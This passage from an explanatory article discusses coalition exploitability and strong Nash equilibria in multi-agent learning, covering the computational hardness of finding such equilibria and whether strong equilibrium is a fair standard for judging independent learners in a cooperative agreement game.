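Next, the team generated games with random payoffs and counted every possible group. Standard learners were again far more exploitable than the MASE. The team also considered the strategies from which no single player would gain by opting out in advance, and found that the one least exploitable by groups came close to the MASE. So in these games, a strategy can be stable against lone changes and still be almost as hard for groups to exploit as possible, but the standard learners ended up at worse equilibria. The two countries at 0.4 are in a similar position, since the agreement at 0.6 is just as safe from lone deviations.

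The larger tests, some with 30 players, used *polymatrix* games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player interactions. For these games, the team counted only deviations by single players and pairs. The standard learners' coalition exploitability increased as the games grew. Part of this increase may come from the measure itself, which is based on the most profitable deviation by any group. A larger game has more pairs, so it is more likely that one of them has a lot to gain.

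These comparisons favour the new method because it minimises the same quantity the team used to judge it, has access to everyone's payoffs and chooses for all the players at once. It is a benchmark for independent learners, but it couldn't replace them in a negotiation between self-interested countries.

The same framework can also calculate the highest total payoff possible when no agent can gain more than a set amount by deviating alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, allowing a gain of up to 0.1 raises this total from 0.4 to 1.0. Agents slightly out of equilibrium can therefore do much better than agents in equilibrium, so researchers should report how much a deviator could gain, not just whether it could gain.

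### How hard the problem is in general

Checking a given set of strategies is the easier task. Gatti and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time when the number of players is fixed and the full payoff table is available. With many players the table is too large to write out, so researchers usually describe such games by a formula. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, show that for games in this compact form, checking is co-NP-complete even for strategies that are already a Nash equilibrium, so no efficient method works for all such games unless P = NP.

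Finding a strong equilibrium is harder. Even for two players, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. For compactly described games without randomisation, Gottlob and colleagues place the question one level above NP, in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder. Liu and colleagues consider a version of their measure that, like strong equilibrium, counts only what every member of a coalition gains. Finding the joint strategy that minimises this version is NP-hard, even approximately and even when the table of joint actions is small.

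A *$t$-strong* equilibrium is weaker than a strong equilibrium because it only has to withstand deviations by groups of up to $t$ players. Kapron and Samieefar prove that for a fixed $t$, finding an approximate $t$-strong equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so about as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Their result requires payoffs to be concave in the joint choices of any group. Their informal statement of the result seems to omit a further condition, because the token game has linear, and therefore concave, payoffs but no equilibrium that withstands deviations by pairs.

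If the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold, no learning algorithm can quickly find a strong equilibrium in every game that has one. This is a worst-case result, and *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (Braggion, Gatti and colleagues, 2015) shows that in two-player games, small random changes to the payoffs make the problem easy on average.

They also show that games with a strong equilibrium in which any player randomises have measure zero among all finite games, so a game with randomly drawn payoffs would practically never have one. This holds even if only deviations by groups of up to two players are considered. Agents that still explore will therefore hardly ever be exactly at a strong equilibrium, so it makes sense to test their most probable actions as well as their full policies.

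(Games with commitments can be exceptions, because different offers often lead to the same outcome. A country could randomise between a step and an indifference curve through the agreement at 0.6 without making it less stable.)

### Is strong equilibrium a fair standard?

Strong equilibria rarely exist, and critics also object that the concept assumes unlimited private communication between the players, as Braggion and colleagues note. The 2023 learners had no such communication and, as independent learners, did not search for joint improvements, so it may seem unreasonable to expect them to find any.

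*Conditional strategy equilibrium* gives a three-player counterexample showing that conditional strategies don't guarantee a strong equilibrium either. But the CCF mechanism has a strong equilibrium whenever the core is non-empty, and one can write it down by hand, as with the offers of (0.6, 0.6) in the two-country game. The general hardness results therefore can't explain why the learners didn't reach one.

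With two players, strong equilibrium isn't especially demanding, because it only adds to Nash equilibrium the requirement that no other agreement be better for both. Players who follow Heitzig's simple adjustment rule usually come close to it, even with three countries.

Strong equilibrium is therefore a fair standard for judging the outcome of the 2023 experiment, but not for judging whether A2C worked as designed. A learner that stays at 0.4 because it can't raise its payoff by changing only its own play has worked as designed, even though the outcome falls short of strong equilibrium.

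A weaker standard that considers only small groups would be easier to test, but it can be badly misleading in public goods games. In Ivanov and colleagues' ten-agent game without a mediator, only groups of six or more gain by contributing while the rest free-ride. Universal free-riding would therefore pass a test of every group of up to five agents, although all ten would be better off contributing. Any test for a public goods game should include the group of all players, even if it omits other groups.
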